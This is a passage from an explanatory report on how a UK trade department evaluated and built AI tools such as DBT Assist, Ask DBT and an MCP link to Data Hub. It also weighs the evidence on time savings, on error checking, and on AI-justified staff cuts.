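Self-reported gains also depend on how the question is worded. METR asked people how much faster they worked with AI, and separately how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One likely reason for the difference is that people did extra tasks only because they had AI, which DBT's evaluators also adjusted for. METR had no measurements to check these answers against, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff,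 who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value.

A department can therefore put some trust in self-reports about which tasks people use a tool for, what annoys them and whether they want to keep it. Comparisons between tasks are somewhat weaker evidence, and the average minutes saved is the weakest.

### Reading and drafting policy documents

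The slowdown on easy tasks in the experiment by Yu and colleagues should not carry over to a long policy document. Spending 49 seconds on a request can slow down a one-minute task, but it hardly matters in one that takes an afternoon. Their results also imply a saving of about 25 seconds on the harder tasks, if easy and hard ones were equally common. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related experiment, reports a saving of 26 seconds on difficult tasks and none on easy ones. People had expected to save 68.5 seconds on average. AI can therefore save more time as the work gets harder while people still overestimate how much it saves.

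Officials probably do make part of the same mistake, in that they forget how much work remains after the AI has answered. That work takes seconds for a one-sentence summary, but for an 80-page consultation response an official has to read the summary, check it against the source and rewrite whatever misses the point. In the cross-government trial, policy teams found that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that contained contrasting opinions, both of which are common in policy work.

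METR's programmers are in some ways a better comparison for such officials. They knew their subject, worked to high standards and had colleagues who reviewed the result. But programmers can run their code to see whether it works, and officials have no similar test to show that a briefing has left out an exception. An official may therefore finish sooner than a programmer would because they haven't noticed a mistake.

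Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who each use AI for a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six. A survey about time would make the second analyst look like the more successful user. Lijo argues that evaluators should also count the errors that reach the reader, with and without AI, and calculate the cost at which the tool stops being worthwhile:

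break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if fixing an error takes less than ten hours on average (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes). A clumsy sentence in an internal email takes far less time to fix, but a wrong tariff in a minister's briefing could easily take more. The published savings of 26, 19 and 56 minutes a day don't account for the time spent fixing such errors.

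## What the department built after the trial

After the trial, DBT turned Redbox@DBT from a general chatbot into a collection of tools for particular jobs. In February 2026 it announced the new name, DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong, who work on it, explain that the old name had become misleading because Redbox carried i.AI's visual design and plans, so staff expected the central government product and got something different. The team first called its version "Assist", then added the department's initials because other parts of government already had a GCS Assist and a Survey Assist.

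Redbox@DBT gave users an empty chat box, so they had to know what to ask. DBT Assist has a menu of what the team calls Tools, each for one recurring job. Staff also use it for general work. A minister's written answer to Parliament in April, *Department for Business and Trade* (Dearden, 2026), gave first drafts, summaries and research as examples.

### The Submissions Checker, InvestLens and the Negotiation Planner

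An official who needs a decision from a minister writes a submission, a paper that sets out the issue and usually recommends a course of action. The Submissions Checker comments on the clarity of a draft's argument and the evidence behind it. The official decides which comments to act on, and the paper still goes to its usual readers.

This is a safer task for an LLM than writing the submission itself, because an official can ignore a bad comment. The bigger risk is that the tool misses a fault, because an official may reread a draft less carefully after it passes the check. If the tool is given only the draft, it also can't detect whether the writer has left out an inconvenient fact.

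InvestLens extracts information about companies from the department's internal databases. DBT has not described it in detail, but *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI* (Mills and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains how DBT Assist does similar work for the Office for Investment, the part of government that helps large investors. The office's advisers used to look up a company in Data Hub, where DBT records its dealings with businesses, and paste what they found into DBT Assist. Now they can ask DBT Assist what contact the department has had with a company and get an answer with links to the original records. They use it to prepare for meetings and write briefings.

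The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to other systems. DBT Assist sends a request to an MCP server, which fetches the relevant records from Data Hub, and the LLM uses them to write its answer. DBT put the server on a private network and had it use the same login as DBT Assist. A login identifies the user but doesn't necessarily determine which records they should see, and in May 2026 the team was still working on more detailed permissions.

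Advisers can check an answer by opening the records it cites, but the briefing will not include meetings that colleagues never logged.

The Negotiation Planner was still in development in February 2026. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe it only as a tool for trade precedents, so a negotiator would presumably enter a subject and get examples of how earlier agreements dealt with it. Someone who knew those agreements would have to check the results, because a country may have accepted a clause in return for a concession in another chapter. Apolitical's page on DBT Assist was updated after BIST replaced DBT, but it repeats the February wording about the planner, so it doesn't show whether the work has progressed.

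DBT relies on its staff to catch mistakes made by all of these tools, as it did in the trial. Its policy, which Dearden quoted to Parliament, requires human review of AI output and holds individuals accountable for the accuracy of their work.

### Narrow tools or a general assistant

Dennen and Chernbumroong, who favour specialised tools over general ones, advise departments to concentrate on a few important tasks. They offer little evidence for this. They quote one policy adviser, who called the Submissions Checker "impressive" and compared it to "an independent pair of eyes". The adviser also said it helped stop documents coming back for corrections. DBT could test this by counting how many submissions come back with and without the tool.

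Other DBT projects support the argument better, because they show that a narrow tool is easier to test. *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (Love, 2026) describes lessons from more than a dozen short projects. Some of the early ones overran because nobody had decided what result would be good enough to stop. Teams now start with a sentence that states what the tool will be given, what it should produce and why that would help. For one experiment, they asked whether a tool with access to DBT's HR policies could answer common questions accurately enough that staff would not need to contact HR. HR specialists can mark those answers right or wrong, but a similar test is much harder to write for a chatbot that is supposed to help with everything.

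The developers of Business Finder benefited from having a clear task, which was to rank companies that might start exporting. An adviser who knows local businesses can quickly see when a poor prospect is near the top of the list. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Building technology with purpose* (2026), the developers had a working version within 12 weeks and trained ten people to use it. These users scored companies themselves and explained their reasons, which helped the team find and correct faults in the ranking, including one involving a fixed reference date for company data.

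The main argument against building specialised tools in-house is that general assistants have spread and improved. DSIT gave their spread as its reason for closing i.AI's Redbox. A newer model in Copilot can improve it at hundreds of tasks at once, while an in-house team has to maintain and retest each of its tools. An official could also give Copilot a draft submission and a standard list of things to check. DBT has not published a comparison of this approach with the Submissions Checker, so it is hard to know how much the specialised tool adds.

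The link to Data Hub is harder to replace, because a general assistant has no information about a private meeting unless it can access the record. That is a reason to build the link, but not necessarily the assistant. Mills and Chernbumroong note that other AI applications in the department can use the same MCP server. A department could therefore build secure connections to its own data and buy the assistant that uses them.

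DBT has not committed to one approach. Love's colleagues have built tools on DBT Assist and directly on Amazon Bedrock, and have also used Copilot agents, which are versions of Microsoft's assistant set up for a particular job. They also found that some problems did not need generative AI, and that some teams were more excited about having an AI tool than about solving a problem. In another written answer, from June 2026, Dearden confirmed that staff had access to both Copilot and DBT Assist. DBT did not routinely allow them to use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

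### What a trial of an old model can still tell a department

The developers' posts about DBT Assist do not name the model it now uses. The trial used Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out in March 2024 and was several generations behind by late 2026. A department choosing a tool now should therefore give little weight to the trial's results on accuracy or time saved, whether good or bad. It should also retest the tasks that DBT excluded because they needed advanced reasoning, since models have become much better at reasoning.

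Findings about people should last longer. The trial could still help a department predict which staff will give up on a tool, what they will want to upload and whether they will understand the security rules. Some findings about the search would also remain useful. In the tile tariff example, a better LLM that received the same two passages would still lack the exception in Annex 4. It would be more likely to find the exception if the new system let it read the whole agreement or search again.

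Better models may also change how carefully people check. The share of answers that contain an error nobody catches is:

uncaught errors = share of answers with an error × share of those errors that users miss

Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model makes an error in 10% of its answers and wary users miss a fifth of those errors. Then 2% of answers contain an uncaught error. If a new model makes an error in only 2% of its answers, but users have come to trust it and miss four-fifths of those errors, 1.6% of answers still contain an uncaught error. The new model makes a fifth as many errors, but the department's briefings contain only slightly fewer mistakes. This is why a department should measure how often users catch errors as well as how often the model makes them.

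DBT could check with fairly little effort how far the trial's results on quality are out of date. It kept copies of conversations with Redbox. If it still has them and the documents, it could give a current model a sample of the old questions, and specialists could mark the old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Ask DBT and staff training

In June 2026, DBT introduced Ask DBT, an assistant that answers staff questions using the department's intranet. Support teams had complained of repeatedly getting the same queries, often about IT equipment, travel or expenses. Ask DBT uses an LLM to answer in plain English and shows the source material beside the answer. The department preferred to build it because ready-made products had licensing costs and were harder to adapt.

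According to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), more than 30% of the people in the trial of Ask DBT used it, and it answered 61% of queries immediately. These figures are hard to judge without the number of people or queries. The people who never used the tool may have had no question to ask. An immediate answer can be wrong. Several people said the tool saved them time, and DBT could check this against the number of routine questions its support teams receive.

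Old intranet pages are a particular problem for tools like Ask DBT. In early experiments, Love's colleagues could not easily tell whether a wrong answer came from outdated content or a hallucination. If an intranet page gives last year's limit for hotel costs, Ask DBT could repeat it accurately and link to the page, and the employee would still claim the wrong amount. The product team uses poor answers to identify pages that need improvement, which may turn out to be one of the tool's main benefits.

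Ask DBT has no licence fees, but the cost of running such tools can rise unexpectedly. Love describes a different experiment with a tool that searched for news about companies at a few pence per search. One user accidentally set off thousands of searches, and a spending limit stopped them before DBT got a large bill.

Ingham (2026), in *Whitehall's AI playbook*, presents Ask DBT as the result of training staff before introducing tools. According to figures released under the Freedom of Information Act, DBT invested in AI courses between 2023 and 2026, including courses on AI governance and AI fundamentals. It also bought subscriptions to the online learning services Pluralsight and O'Reilly for its digital and data teams. The article does not include the number of people who finished a course or the cost of the training.

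The order of events is less straightforward than the article suggests, because DBT was already testing Redbox in 2024, in the middle of those years. Courses for technical teams may have helped DBT to build Ask DBT, but they are not evidence that ordinary users knew how to check its answers. DBT also offered more general training. In September 2025, Dearden (2025) told Parliament that DBT had made approved AI tools and training available to nearly 4,000 officials, but that figure does not show how many of them took the training.

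### The AI³ contract

DBT also planned to bring in outside specialists to help build and run its AI tools. On 16 October 2025, the day DSIT announced the end of i.AI's Redbox, it invited companies to bid for work worth an estimated £9 million, or £10.8 million with VAT. The Department for Business and Trade's *AI³ Delivery Partners Project* (2025) divides the work equally among three teams:

| Team | Work | Estimated value without VAT |
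|---|---|---|
| AI Lab | Finds possible uses for AI and tests them in short experiments | £3 million |
| AI Factory | Turns successful experiments into tools that staff can use | £3 million |
| AI Operations | Maintains the tools and extends them to more users | £3 million |

The specialists would work under civil servants and help them develop their own skills. The AI Operations specialists would also monitor the cost and environmental impact of the tools, including their use of LLMs. DBT expected to choose suppliers on 19 May 2026, with contracts running from 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2028. It could extend them by a year, for up to £1 million per team.

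If the £9 million covers only the first two years, it comes to £4.5 million a year. At the list price, Copilot licences for 8,000 staff, roughly the department's size before its planned job cuts, would cost about half that. The comparison is rough because the specialists would work on much more than a rival to Copilot, and DBT would need some of them even if it bought its main assistant from Microsoft.

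The Department for Business and Trade's notices on the government's procurement website date from August and October 2025, months before the planned decision, so they do not show who won the contracts or whether the work began on time.

### The dispute over the "AI-enabled" restructure

While DBT was expanding its use of AI, it was planning to employ far fewer people. The 2025 Spending Review announced a £63 million cut to DBT's administration and day-to-day budget by 2029–30, according to the National Audit Office's *DBT overview 2024-25* (2025). The Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers* reports that, under a programme called Future DBT, the department planned to go from 8,000 staff to 6,500, with 900 job losses in Britain and 600 overseas. It also describes a shift from export advisers towards digital and AI-enabled services.

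Unions had objected to the cuts since at least September 2025. Prospect and the FDA, which both represent civil servants, wrote to the department's permanent secretary about their size and speed. Bectu's *Prospect and FDA raise concerns over job cuts* (2025) reports that DBT planned to cut its Business Group, which supports major industries, by 38% by March 2026. Another civil service union, PCS, criticised a 40% cut to the team that directly helps small and medium-sized firms export. It accused DBT of planning "hastily and without proper consultation".

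The argument about AI became more explicit in July 2026, when Newman (2026), a former international trade adviser, wrote in *Technology cannot replace trust* that the restructure would leave only a "skeleton staff" of these advisers for the whole of England. The advisers help smaller firms deal with foreign regulations and find customers abroad. Bryant (2026) told Parliament in *Trade Promotion* that the department employed 140 of them in January 2026.

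Newman, now the FDA's national officer for DBT, does not oppose AI and thinks it could free advisers from routine work. But Newman argues that firms value an adviser they trust who knows their business, and that a chatbot can't provide this. Newman believes that DBT hid the change inside a wider reorganisation, so that it got less public attention than it deserved, and wants the department to involve staff and unions in such decisions. As a union official, Newman has an interest in protecting these jobs, but also knows first-hand what the advisers do.

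The article includes no reply from the department, though ministers had defended the changes the previous November. When an MP asked how the cuts would affect small exporters, Bryant (2025), in *Department for Business and Trade*, replied that DBT would use technology to provide support that was more cost-effective and easier to find. Firms could now get all of it in one place, the Business Growth Service. Bryant gave the same explanation when asked whether DBT had consulted businesses. In another answer, Bryant accepted that some overseas markets would have fewer export support staff.

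Bryant referred to the government's Trade Strategy and to requests from businesses, while Newman cited FDA research on what civil servants think of automation. Neither relied on evidence from the department's AI trials. DBT tested Redbox and Copilot on its officials' own work, so even an excellent result would have shown little about whether software could advise a furniture maker on selling to Japan. The department had also found no evidence that the time saved by Copilot improved productivity.

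DBT's chatbot for exporters is more relevant. Hellstrom (2025), in *Launching the Export Support Chatbot*, presents it as a way to help small businesses that have little time to learn how exporting works, and DBT has a separate register entry for it. A chatbot can serve any number of firms, whereas 140 advisers can't get to know every small company that might export. It may therefore be more useful as an addition to the service than as a replacement for an adviser. To test this, DBT could have randomly offered some firms the chatbot alone and others the chatbot with an adviser, then compared how many began to export.

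### The plan and the tools under BIST

The creation of BIST in July 2026 does not seem to have reversed the cuts. The Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce, writing after the change, expected the new department to operate "at a reduced capacity". It listed the closure of the Bristol office and reviews of offices in Leeds, Glasgow, Newcastle, Cambridge and Nottingham. It also reported that the British Chambers of Commerce hoped local chambers could do more to advise businesses as a result.

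The tools also survived the merger. Apolitical lists DBT Assist, still under its old name, as BIST's suite of AI tools, and the post about Business Finder appeared in late August. Ministers meanwhile wanted officials to feel freer to use AI. On 1 October, three days after BIST published the Redbox evaluation, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged civil servants to limit their use of AI.
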